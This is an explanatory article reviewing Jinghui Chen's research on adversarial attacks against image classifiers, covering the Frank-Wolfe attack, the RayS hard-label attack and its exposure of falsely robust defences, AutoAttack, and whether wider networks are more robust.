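# Jinghui Chen's early research on adversarial robustness: Frank-Wolfe attacks, RayS and wide networks

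## 2018 to 2020: adversarial examples and the Frank-Wolfe attack

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example. In the standard case, the model is an image classifier, and the alteration is a pattern of pixel changes too faint for a person to notice but enough to change a correct label to a wrong one. Jinghui Chen, a computer scientist who earned a doctorate under Quanquan Gu at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and later became a professor at Penn State, co-wrote three papers on the problem between 2018 and 2021. One introduced the Frank-Wolfe attack, a way of computing adversarial examples. Another introduced RayS, an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels, and a third examined whether wider networks are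 more robust.

Without a limit on how much an attacker may change an image, replacing a photograph of a dog with one of a cat would count as an attack. Researchers therefore limit the size of the perturbation to ε, usually measured by the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the attacker may change every pixel value in the image, but none by more than 0.05. Geometrically, the allowed images fill a box centred on the original.

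Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. *Evaluating and Understanding Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (Chen, 2021) distinguishes three levels. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients, which show how each pixel affects the loss (the error measure that training reduces). In a score-based black-box attack, which Chen's papers simply call "black-box", the attacker can only send inputs (queries) and read the score the model gives each class. In a hard-label attack, the attacker can send queries but sees only the predicted label.

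The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015. It moves each pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, which is given by the sign of the gradient at that pixel. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, takes several smaller steps of the same kind. After each step, it moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit.

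PGD is also the usual engine of the main defence, adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples computed along the way. Written out, the training problem is

min over θ of (1/n) Σ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(x_i + δ, y_i; θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights, ℓ for the loss, Δ for the set of allowed changes, and x_i and y_i for the i-th of n training images and its label. The inner maximum looks for the worst allowed change to each image, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to cope with it. Writing in 2021, Chen judged that defences had seen little algorithmic improvement since the invention of adversarial training.

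### Chen's route into the subject

Chen worked on optimisation before turning to adversarial examples. Chen graduated in electronic engineering and information science from the University of Science and Technology of China in 2015, began a doctorate with Gu at the University of Virginia, and later moved with Gu to UCLA. Chen's early papers were about optimisation under sparsity constraints, estimating precision matrices and detecting outliers. Chen credits the turn to adversarial machine learning to a remote internship in 2018 at JD AI Research, the laboratory of a Chinese online retailer, and to its supervisor, Jinfeng Yi. Chen's first paper on adversarial examples drew on this background in optimisation, applying an algorithm from 1956 to attacks.

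The first half of the dissertation, Chapters 2 and 3, covers evaluating robustness and includes the Frank-Wolfe attack and RayS. The second half, Chapters 4 to 6, is about understanding robustness. Chapter 4, joint work with Xiao Zhang, derives an upper bound on the robustness that any classifier in a broad class could reach on a given distribution of images, and shows that the best existing classifiers fall far below it. Chapter 5, joint work with Boxi Wu, is the study of network width. Chapter 6 proposes "backward smoothing", a way of choosing starting points that makes fast, single-step adversarial training more stable.

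### How the Frank-Wolfe attack works

The attack has two rather different versions. In *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Yi and Gu (2018) used a variant that aims at a box somewhat larger than the allowed one and then projects back. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2020) dropped the enlarged box and added momentum in the conference paper of the same title. The description below covers the 2020 version.

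The attacks are targeted, meaning the attacker picks a wrong label in advance and tries to make the model output it. This is harder than causing just any error. Let f(x) be the loss of image x against the target label, so a low f means the model is close to outputting that label. The attacker tries to minimise f while keeping x within the box of radius ε around the original image, x_ori.

Each iteration starts by computing the gradient of f at the current image x(t) and mixing it into a running average, m(t) = β·m(t−1) + (1 − β)·∇f(x(t)). This average is the momentum term, and β sets how long old gradients linger in it. The algorithm then treats f as if it were linear and asks which point of the whole box would make it smallest. For most shapes this linear minimization would be expensive, but for an L∞ box the answer is immediate. Each pixel contributes to the linear function separately,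 so each should go to whichever end of its allowed range lowers f, and the solution is the corner v(t) = x_ori − ε·sign(m(t)). Finally, the image moves a fraction γ of the way towards that corner. Put together, the update is

x(t+1) = x(t) − γε·sign(m(t)) − γ(x(t) − x_ori)

The new image is a weighted average of two points in the box, so it always stays inside and doesn't need to be projected back, though pixel values must still be kept between 0 and 1. If the algorithm takes just one step from the original image with γ = 1, the last term is zero and the update is the same as FGSM.

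The term −γ(x(t) − x_ori) pulls the image back towards the original at every step, which Chen and colleagues call the method's key advantage. They argue that PGD tends to push its adversarial examples to the edge of the box, while Frank-Wolfe should find examples with less distortion, meaning a smaller L∞ distance from the original.

### Smaller distortion, or smaller steps?

The white-box results seem to strongly support the Frank-Wolfe attack. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Chen and colleagues attacked the Inception V3 network on 250 images with ε = 0.05. PGD and Frank-Wolfe both succeeded every time, but PGD took 8.7 iterations on average and ended with a distortion of 0.049, while Frank-Wolfe took 4.8 and ended at 0.019. FGSM succeeded only 1.2% of the time. On 1,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with ε = 0.3, the difference in distortion was much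 smaller. PGD ended at 0.277 after 6.2 iterations, and Frank-Wolfe at 0.256 after 3.3.

Much of Frank-Wolfe's speed advantage comes from momentum. Chen and colleagues also tested MI-FGSM, an iterated form of FGSM that has momentum but no Frank-Wolfe step. On ImageNet it took 5.0 iterations, barely more than Frank-Wolfe. But its distortion was 0.049, the same as PGD's, so momentum cannot explain the difference in distortion between Frank-Wolfe and PGD.

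Suppose the gradient for a single pixel keeps the same sign throughout, so that both methods push the pixel steadily in one direction. The distances below follow from the two update rules with ε = 0.05 and are not taken from the paper.

| Iteration | Frank-Wolfe, γ = 0.3 | Frank-Wolfe, γ = 0.1 | PGD, step 0.02 | PGD, step 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0150 | 0.0050 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.0255 | 0.0095 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
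| 3 | 0.0329 | 0.0136 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.0416 | 0.0205 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.0486 | 0.0326 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Frank-Wolfe also moves toward the edge of the box, but slows down as it approaches, covering a distance of ε(1 − (1 − γ)^t) in t steps. Whether it produces less distortion than PGD therefore depends on the step sizes and on stopping before it reaches the edge.

Both conditions seem to hold in the ImageNet experiment. Chen and colleagues used a grid search to choose step sizes of γ = 0.1 for Frank-Wolfe and 0.03 for PGD, according to the appendix to the arXiv paper. The appendix doesn't give a stopping rule, but according to the 2018 text every algorithm stopped at its first success, and an average of 4.8 iterations makes little sense otherwise. With γ = 0.1, no pixel can move more than about 0.020 in 4.8 steps. The reported distortion of 0.019 is almost exactly this limit, so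 the pixels that moved most moved about as far as the step size allowed. PGD with a step of 0.03 reaches the edge of the allowed region on its second step. With a step of 0.004, PGD would also reach only 0.02 after five iterations, but the smallest step in the ImageNet grid was 0.01. Much of the gap between PGD's distortion of 0.049 and Frank-Wolfe's 0.019 therefore plausibly comes from the choice of step size and not from avoiding projection.

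The 2018 experiments also suggest that Frank-Wolfe's claim to speed is better supported than its claim to low distortion. Chen and colleagues searched for the best ε for each white-box method, which gave PGD a fair chance to find small changes too. PGD had slightly lower distortion (0.0027 against 0.0034 for Frank-Wolfe), but Frank-Wolfe was nearly three times as fast (13.7 seconds per image against 39.1). The comparison is imperfect because these experiments used the earlier version of Frank-Wolfe, without momentum.

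### Attacking from scores alone

Without access to the weights, the attacker has to estimate the gradient from queries. Doing this by changing one pixel value at a time and measuring how the scores change would require a new estimate, at every step of the attack, for each of the 268,203 values in a 299 × 299 ImageNet input with three colours.

The score-based version of the Frank-Wolfe attack estimates the gradient by shifting the whole image in random directions. It draws a random direction u, queries the model at x + δu and x − δu for some small δ, and divides the difference in loss by 2δ to get roughly the slope of the loss along u. Multiplying u by this slope gives a crude estimate of the gradient, and averaging over b random directions improves it. If u is a random vector of length 1, the estimate must also be multiplied by d, the number of pixel values, because on average only 1/d of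 the vector's squared length lies along any one coordinate. Gaussian vectors don't need this factor. The algorithm uses the estimate in place of the true gradient and is otherwise unchanged. Momentum also reduces some of the noise in the estimates, because it averages over past steps.

Chen and colleagues compared this with two existing attacks, allowing each at most 50,000 queries per image. NES-PGD feeds a similar random estimate into PGD, while the Bandit attack reuses prior information about the gradient to save queries. On ImageNet, the Gaussian version of Frank-Wolfe succeeded on 98.4% of images with an average of about 15,100 queries. NES-PGD succeeded on 88.0% with about 26,300, and Bandit on 72.0% with about 27,200. These averages include failed attempts, which raises the figures for the weaker attacks. On successful attempts alone, Frank-Wolfe still needed fewer queries than NES-PGD,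 about 14,500 compared with 23,100. On MNIST the success rates were closer, at 99.9% for Frank-Wolfe and 96.8% for NES-PGD, but NES-PGD used almost five times as many queries.

This result looks firmer than the one on distortion. It also appeared in 2018, before the method used momentum. With a cap of 500,000 queries, Frank-Wolfe succeeded on every image with about 22,300 queries, and NES-PGD on 98.0% with about 34,100. The result does not depend on low distortion. Chen and colleagues noted in 2018 that both attacks changed the images by very nearly the maximum allowed.

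### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Chen and colleagues also proved that the attack converges, and believed theirs was the first such proof for Frank-Wolfe with momentum on nonconvex functions, the kind of function a neural network's loss usually is. Progress in the proof is measured by the Frank-Wolfe gap,

g(x) = max over z in the box of ⟨z − x, −∇f(x)⟩

which is the most that a linear approximation of the loss could still fall if the image moved to some other point of the box. The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly when x is a stationary point, one where no small allowed move promises any improvement.

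The theorem makes two assumptions. The box has a finite diameter D, which is trivially true, and f is L-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. If the attack runs for T iterations with a suitable constant step size, the smallest gap it meets along the way is at most

√(2·C·L·D²·(f(x(0)) − f(x*)) / T), with C = (1 + β)/(1 − β)

where x* is the best point in the box. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many iterations.

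In the proof, smoothness guarantees that each step lowers the loss by at least γ times the current gap, minus two error terms. One comes from the curvature of the loss and is at most LD²γ²/2. The other comes from following m(t) instead of the true gradient, and a lemma shows that m(t) differs from the gradient by at most γβLD/(1 − β). The loss can fall by at most f(x(0)) − f(x*) over T steps, so the gaps cannot all be large.

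Momentum weakens this guarantee. The constant C is 1 when β = 0 and 19 when β = 0.9, the value used in the white-box experiments, which makes the bound about 4.4 times looser. The arXiv proof for the score-based attack replaces C with (3 − β)/(1 − β), which also grows with β and is about 2,000 at β = 0.999, the value used on ImageNet. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the speed-up that Chen and colleagues observed with momentum.

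The theory differs from practice in other ways. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the smoothness assumption does not hold for neural networks in general, but cite a finding that batch normalization, a common component of such networks, makes the loss considerably smoother. Convergence to a stationary point also does not guarantee a successful attack, because the model may still classify that image correctly. The theorem for the score-based version uses b = Td random directions per step. For an ImageNet image and only ten iterations, that is about 2.7 million directions per step, each requiring two queries, while the experiments used 25 directions.

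### Robust networks and later work

Besides the undefended networks above, Chen and colleagues attacked a network that had been adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255. Frank-Wolfe's white-box advantage over PGD almost disappeared. It succeeded on 24.3% of images and PGD on 24.0%, with distortions of 7.48/255 and 7.49/255, and both took nearly 16 iterations. The score-based attack kept more of its lead. Its better variant succeeded on 19.0% of images, compared with 9.4% for NES-PGD, although another attack, NAttack, reached 20.0%.

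In *Understanding Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2021) offered an explanation for the vanishing gap. They replaced PGD with the Frank-Wolfe attack in adversarial training and reported robustness on a par with ordinary adversarial training. Using Frank-Wolfe made the perturbation easy to analyse, because after K steps it is ε times a weighted average of the gradient signs from those steps. The average is at a corner of the box if the signs never change, but signs that flip often cancel out and leave a small perturbation.

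Tsiligkaridis and Roberts measure distortion differently from Chen, using the Euclidean length (L2 norm) of the change as a share of the greatest length the box allows. By that measure, 20-step Frank-Wolfe attacks on standard networks produced smaller changes than PGD. Small steps are unlikely to be the reason here, because their step-size schedule, γ = c/(c + k) with k counting from zero, sends the first step all the way to the FGSM corner. Any later shrinkage must come from changes in the gradient's signs. Chen's claim therefore seems to have some merit, at least for networks without a defence. Against adversarially trained networks, both attacks came close to the maximum length. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts proved that a Frank-Wolfe change this long implies few sign changes and an end point near the original FGSM step, which fits the idea that adversarial training flattens the loss around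 each image.

A workshop version from the same year, *On Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, used the connection in FW-Adapt, a training method that measures distortion during training and sets the number of attack steps accordingly. The final version, *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (2022), targets a known weakness of fast, single-step adversarial training, in which robustness can suddenly collapse partway through.

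Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025) evaluated the attack again in December 2025. Their paper, *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, compared PGD with plain Frank-Wolfe, Frank-Wolfe with momentum and a variant that can step away from poor earlier choices. They attacked a logistic regression model on MNIST and two networks on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-56 and a Vision Transformer. All their results tables use the L1 norm, which limits the sum of all pixel changes instead of the largest one, so these results don't retest Chen's claim about L∞ distortion.

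Frank-Wolfe suits the L1 norm well because its linear minimization only has to pick the pixel value with the largest gradient, while projection is awkward under that norm. On the ResNet-56, which classifies 94.37% of unaltered test images correctly, ten steps of plain Frank-Wolfe with a total budget of 64/255 lowered accuracy to 92.08%, compared with 94.19% for PGD. Frank-Wolfe changed fewer than three pixel values per image on average, while PGD changed nearly 3,000, and it ran about a hundred times faster. Both attacks were weak, since even Frank-Wolfe lowered accuracy by little more than two percentage points.

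Momentum brought no clear gain. On the ResNet-56, the attack with momentum left accuracy at 92.13%, making it marginally weaker than plain Frank-Wolfe, and on logistic regression the two performed almost identically. Korotkova and Katrutsa also report that plain Frank-Wolfe beat its rivals on the Vision Transformer, but the ten-step accuracies behind that claim are identical to those for the ResNet-56, probably because of a copying error. After five steps, the Vision Transformer's accuracy had fallen from 97.28% to 97.21%.

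## 2020: RayS and the detection of falsely robust models

The score-based Frank-Wolfe attack needs the model's score for every class, but many systems show users only the predicted label. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) introduced an L∞ attack that uses only this label. Chen and Gu also used it to test defences, and found that three with excellent published results were weaker than ordinary adversarial training.

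### Why labels alone reveal so little

Suppose a model is 90% confident that an image shows a dog, and a small change to the pixels lowers this to 85%. The label is still "dog", so an attacker who sees only labels can't tell this useful change from one that had no effect. Labels help the attacker only near the decision boundary, where the prediction changes, and finding that boundary requires querying the model.

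Earlier hard-label attacks tried to estimate gradients. OPT, from 2019, defines g(d) as the distance from the original image to the decision boundary in direction d, and searches for the direction with the smallest g. Each value of g takes a binary search, and each gradient estimate takes several values of g, so OPT needs many queries. SignOPT checks only whether a slightly different direction makes g larger or smaller. This takes one query, at the old distance along the new direction, but gives a cruder gradient estimate. HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA) estimates the gradient at a point on the boundary and uses it to move closer to the original image.

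All three attacks originally targeted the L2 norm and treated L∞ as an extension. A change with a small L2 norm may still alter a few pixel values a great deal, which makes its L∞ norm large. Chen and Gu argue that this mismatch and the cost of estimating gradients made hard-label attacks perform far worse than other L∞ attacks.

### How RayS searches

RayS doesn't estimate gradients. It considers only directions in which every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount, which are the sign vectors in {−1, 1}^d for an image with d pixel values. These directions point to the corners of the L∞ box. The FGSM step ends at a corner, and earlier work had found that PGD's solutions mostly lie at corners too. There are still 2^d such directions, so RayS searches them greedily:

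1. It starts with every sign positive and the best distance set to infinity.
2. It flips all the signs in one block of the image. The first block is the whole image.
3. It makes one query along the new direction, at the best distance found so far. If the model still gives the correct label there, RayS discards the flip.
4. If the label is wrong, RayS runs a binary search for the point where it changes. It keeps the new direction if the distance is shorter.
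5. After trying every block, it halves the blocks and repeats the process.

The fast check in step 3 saves most of the queries. SignOPT makes a similar check but uses the result to estimate a gradient, while RayS drops directions that fail. Flipping whole blocks also helps, because the gradients of different pixels are often correlated. The attacker has nothing to tune except the query limit.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, so d = 3,072. RayS scales each direction to length 1, so moving a distance r changes every pixel value by r/√d, before any clipping to the valid range. Since √3,072 is about 55.4, the usual limit of ε = 0.031 corresponds to r of about 1.72. Narrowing an interval of that length to 0.001, the tolerance in the released code, takes 11 queries. A flip therefore uses one query if it fails the check and about 12 if it passes.

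Algorithm 2 in the RayS paper reverses the update rule for the binary search. If the label at the midpoint is unchanged, the boundary should lie further out, so the search should continue in the outer half. The printed version moves the outer end inwards instead, so it can return a distance close to zero at which the label never changed. Chen and Gu's released code uses the correct rule, so this looks like a printing error, not a flaw in the experiments.

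### What the theorem guarantees

Chen and Gu prove that the basic version of RayS, which flips one sign at a time, ends at a local optimum if given enough queries. This is a direction from which no single sign flip brings the boundary closer. The proof is by contradiction. If a flip could still bring the boundary closer, the algorithm would find it on a later pass and would not yet have finished.

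The theorem does not rule out a better direction that differs in two or more signs, or one that doesn't point to a corner. It also doesn't guarantee that the boundary found lies within ε. The fast check relies on an unstated assumption that a ray stays on the wrong side once it has crossed the boundary. If the label along a ray becomes wrong and then correct again before the best distance found so far, RayS misses the nearer crossing.

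The theorem's requirement of enough queries is hard to meet for large images. Flipping each sign individually once takes at least 3,072 queries on CIFAR-10 and well over 100,000 on ImageNet. The ImageNet experiments were limited to 10,000 queries and never completed such a pass, so the theorem does not explain their results.

### Results on undefended models

Chen and Gu first attacked ordinary networks, using 1,000 correctly classified images per dataset and at most 10,000 queries per image. The perturbation limit was 0.3 on MNIST, 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of images on which each attack succeeded.

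| Model | OPT | SignOPT | HSJA | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 20.9 | 62.8 | 91.2 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 31.0 | 60.1 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 14.2 | 36.0 | 19.9 | 99.8 |
| ImageNet Inception V3 | 21.9 | 39.9 | 23.7 | 98.9 |

On CIFAR-10, HSJA nearly matched RayS's success rate but needed more queries, 1,022 on average against 793. The gap in success rate was large on ImageNet, where HSJA succeeded on a fifth of the images with ResNet-50. Its median there was 183 queries, lower than the 296 for RayS, but the medians count only successful attacks, and HSJA presumably succeeded on the easiest images.

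Chen and Gu acknowledge that SignOPT performed poorly because it was designed for L2, and that this doesn't contradict its original results. The success rates are therefore good evidence that RayS is the better choice under L∞, but not that it is a better hard-label attack in general. RayS also averaged 748 queries on Inception V3, compared with about 15,100 for the score-based Frank-Wolfe attack at the same ε. That comparison is unfairly favorable to RayS, because the Frank-Wolfe attack was targeted and RayS was not.

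### Three falsely robust defences

A falsely robust model resists the usual attacks but fails against a different one. To look for such models, Chen and Gu tested five defences on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with ε = 0.031 and at most 40,000 queries per image. Two were well established: adversarial training and TRADES, a variant with a different training loss. The other three were recent and claimed better results:

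- Sensible Adversarial Training (SENSE) stops computing each training attack as soon as it has fooled the model.
- Feature Scattering computes its training attacks without using the labels.
- Adversarial Interpolation creates altered labels to go with its altered images.

In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang (2019) reported 70.5% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 44.9% for standard adversarial training.

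The next table shows the robust accuracy, in per cent, that Chen and Gu measured. PGD-100 is PGD with 100 steps and the usual cross-entropy loss. CW-100 is the same attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss, which compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the other classes.

| Defence | PGD-100 | CW-100 | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Training | 50.6 | 51.5 | 54.0 |
| TRADES | 56.3 | 55.3 | 57.3 |
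| SENSE | 60.1 | 57.9 | 42.5 |
| Feature Scattering | 70.4 | 54.8 | 44.5 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 75.3 | 68.9 | 46.9 |

Feature Scattering looks about 20 points more robust than adversarial training under PGD-100, but almost 10 points less robust under RayS. The "28%" that the abstract gives for the largest drop from PGD to RayS is in percentage points. Adversarial Interpolation's accuracy falls from 75.3% to 46.9%, a relative drop of more than a third.

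RayS was only partly responsible for exposing Feature Scattering. Changing the loss function from cross-entropy to Carlini-Wagner had already removed 15.6 of the 25.9 points that separate PGD-100 from RayS. But under the Carlini-Wagner attack alone, Feature Scattering would still have been ahead of adversarial training.

### Why the usual attacks missed them

Chen and Gu's explanation is that attacks using the same loss function have the same weaknesses. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 40% for each of two altered images. In one, a single wrong class has 39%, so the predicted label is close to changing. In the other, the remaining 60% is spread evenly over nine classes, so each has less than 7%. Cross-entropy is the same for both images, so it can't guide an attack toward the first. Chen and Gu say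 similar cases exist for the Carlini-Wagner loss. RayS instead compares distances to the decision boundary, and a shorter distance is always better.

Two score-based attacks in the same experiments support this explanation. SignHunter, which uses cross-entropy, reduced Feature Scattering's accuracy to 67.3%, close to PGD's 70.4%. Square Attack, which uses the Carlini-Wagner loss, reduced it to 55.3%, close to CW-100's 54.8%. Neither attack uses the model's gradients, so these defences can't have looked strong only because attacks couldn't compute useful gradients.

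Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, blamed PGD's fixed step size as well as its loss function. On Adversarial Interpolation, PGD with cross-entropy and a step of ε/10 left 74.3% accuracy. With a new loss and a step of 2ε, it left 49.7%, close to the RayS result. A well-chosen gradient attack could therefore have exposed most of the weakness.

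### Average decision boundary distance

Robust accuracy measures only whether the decision boundary lies within ε of each image. When ε is 0.031, a model that barely resists changes of that size can score the same as one that resists changes of 0.1. Chen and Gu therefore proposed a second metric, average decision boundary distance, which is the L∞ distance from a test image to the nearest decision boundary, averaged over all test images. It doesn't depend on ε and needs only the model's predicted labels.

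The metric depends heavily on the attack used to measure it. For the adversarially trained network, RayS gives 0.038, HSJA 0.060 and SignOPT 0.202. No attack is certain to find the nearest boundary, so each figure is best read as an upper estimate. With RayS, TRADES scores 0.040, and the three exposed defences score between 0.029 and 0.031.

Chen and Gu also published a leaderboard of 16 models ranked by this distance. The top entry, at 0.0480, comes from Chen's work with Boxi Wu on network width and uses extra training data. Chen's backward smoothing scores 0.0403, the same as TRADES.

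### What a high score proves

Each successful RayS attack produces an image that the model misclassifies, so low robust accuracy under RayS shows that the defence is weak at that ε. High robust accuracy proves little, because RayS may have failed to find adversarial examples that exist. This happened with the two sound defences. PGD-100 lowered the robust accuracy of adversarial training to 50.6%, while RayS lowered it only to 54.0%. On TRADES, CW-100 lowered robust accuracy two points further than RayS did.

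On the leaderboard, accuracy under RayS is also higher than the previously reported figure for 12 of the 16 models. The exceptions are the three exposed defences and MART, whose reported accuracy of 65.0% fell to 62.2% under RayS. Chen and Gu describe RayS as a "sanity check" and refer readers to AutoAttack for the best estimate of robust accuracy.

### AutoAttack becomes the standard test

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein introduced in March 2020, a few months before RayS appeared at the KDD conference. They wanted a reliable test that didn't need tuning for each defence.

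Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with a step of 2ε and halve it at set checkpoints if the loss has stopped rising fast enough. One uses cross-entropy. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_y is the raw score of the correct class, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. Because the loss is divided by their difference, multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves it unchanged. This matters because a model with very large scores can be so confident that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow.

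The third attack, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs only the model's output scores. AutoAttack counts the model as failing on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 40 published classifiers. For defences without randomness, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper in 32 of 33 cases, and by more than 10 points in 13. Those 13 included the three defences that RayS exposed. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 36.1% for SENSE, 38.8% for Feature Scattering and 38.6% for Adversarial Interpolation, compared with 44.3% for adversarial training and 53.2% for TRADES. All five figures are lower than those from RayS, though the comparison is approximate because AutoAttack was run on the full test set.

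RayS was distinctive in exposing these defences without using any scores or gradients, although it was neither the first nor the strongest test to expose them. Croce and Hein's figures also support Chen and Gu's case for measuring distance, because the most effective single attack in the set on all three defences was FAB, which, like RayS, tries to minimise the distance to the boundary.

Croce and Hein hoped AutoAttack would become "the minimal test for any new defense", and it largely did. By 2022, the public leaderboard RobustBench listed the accuracy of more than 120 defences under AutoAttack, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

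### Later hard-label attacks

Recent work on hard-label attacks has mostly returned to estimating gradients. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, ICLR 2025) presented Prior-OPT, which takes gradients from surrogate models that the attacker can fully inspect and uses them as candidate directions. It then queries the target model to see how much each direction helps, so that a poor surrogate gets little weight. Against CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, Prior-OPT with five surrogates succeeded on 89.8% of images within 10,000 queries, compared with 19.4% for SignOPT.

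The same group added momentum the following year. At AAAI 2026, Xu, Cheng and colleagues introduced ARS-OPT in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*. The method estimates the gradient slightly ahead of the current direction. After 10,000 queries against a Swin Transformer, its average L2 change was 7.21, compared with 9.90 for SignOPT. A version with two surrogate models reached 3.23, better than Prior-OPT's 4.90.

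Neither paper compares its attacks with RayS. Both describe RayS as limited to untargeted L∞ attacks, and their main results use the L2 norm. Xu and colleagues compare against 13 other attacks and report only L2 changes. Ma and colleagues compare 11 attacks under L2 and add a smaller L∞ experiment, but its only outside baselines are SignOPT, the related SVM-OPT, and Tangent Attack.

RayS would probably have done well in that L∞ experiment. The best method there reached an average change of 0.080 on Inception V3 after 10,000 queries. In 2020, with the same architecture and query limit, RayS needed a change of at most 0.05 for 98.9% of images. Even if each remaining image needed the largest possible change of 1, the average would be about 0.06. The two experiments used different samples of images, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a direct test.

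## 2020 to 2021: whether wider networks are more robust

Adversarial training and TRADES, the two defences that held up best against RayS, reached their best published results on very wide networks. The width of an image network is the number of channels in each layer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, had concluded that a network needs far more capacity to resist attacks than to classify unaltered images. Adversarial training has to separate not only the images but also the boxes of allowed changes around them, which can take a much more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues made a standard network ten times wider on CIFAR-10, its accuracy rose on both unaltered and attacked images.

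*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) disputed early on that more capacity makes networks more robust. It called surplus capacity a liability and pointed out that Mądry's models did not use all of their capacity.

Boxi Wu and Chen, as equal contributors, examined the question with Deng Cai, Xiaofei He and Gu. They first released their paper in October 2020 as *Does Network Width Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, and wrote in the abstract that greater width "may not help robustness". For the 2021 NeurIPS version, they changed the title to *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* and made the abstract more conditional. In it, they wrote that wider networks may be less robust if they keep the same robust regularization parameter, λ, and that they need a larger λ to reach their potential.

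### What λ controls

Wu and colleagues write the training problem as minimising

(1/n) Σ [ ℓ(x_i, y_i; θ) + λ · max over δ in Δ of ( ℓ(x_i + δ, y_i; θ) − ℓ(x_i, y_i; θ) ) ]

The first term, the natural risk, is the loss on the unaltered image. The second, the robust regularization, is the most that an allowed change to the image can add to that loss. With λ = 1, the two copies of the natural loss cancel, leaving ordinary adversarial training. A larger λ puts more weight on keeping predictions stable.

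TRADES has the same structure but a different second term:

ℓ(x_i, y_i; θ) + λ · max over δ in Δ of KL( p(x_i) ‖ p(x_i + δ) )

Here p(x) is the model's list of class probabilities for x, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ. The correct label no longer appears in the second term, so TRADES penalises any change of prediction, even from a wrong class to the right one. Its inventors recommended λ = 6. Wu and colleagues say the inventors tuned λ on a small network and then used the same value on a much wider one.

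### Correct and stable

Robust accuracy is the share of images that meet two conditions: the model classifies the unaltered image correctly, and no allowed change to the image alters the predicted label. Natural accuracy is the share that meet the first condition. Wu and colleagues found no existing metric for the second, so they introduced perturbation stability, the share of images whose predicted label stays the same under every allowed change, whether or not that label is correct.

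Wu and colleagues argue that the trade-off is between natural accuracy and perturbation stability, and that robust accuracy results from it. Earlier work had described a trade-off between natural and robust accuracy, but they object that these two are coupled, because a misclassified image can never be robust. A network that labels every image "dog" is perfectly stable, since no perturbation changes its answer, but on the ten equally common classes of CIFAR-10 its natural and robust accuracy are both 10%. Stability falls during training as the network learns to tell classes apart.

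The distinction also helps explain a known problem, the fall in robust accuracy late in adversarial training. Wu and colleagues traced most of the fall to declining stability, while natural accuracy held up. The trade-off between natural accuracy and stability isn't strict, though. In their comparison of nine published models, training with extra unlabelled images improved both.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

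Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer WideResNets with TRADES at 1, 5 and 10 times the basic width, three times each. They attacked the models using 20-step PGD with ε = 8/255. The table gives average percentages at the usual λ = 6. The last column, which is not in the paper, is stability minus robust accuracy.

| Width | Natural accuracy | Perturbation stability | Robust accuracy | Stable but wrong |
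|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.26 | 69.33 | 47.81 | 21.52 |
| 5 | 84.44 | 68.27 | 54.45 | 13.82 |
| 10 | 84.90 | 67.25 | 54.18 | 13.07 |

Stability falls as width grows, as Wu and colleagues say. But the narrowest network scores highest because stability also counts images that a network gets wrong both before and after an attack. Among correctly classified images, the wider networks are slightly more stable, with a stable share of 64.5% at width 5 and 63.8% at width 10, compared with 62.7% at width 1.

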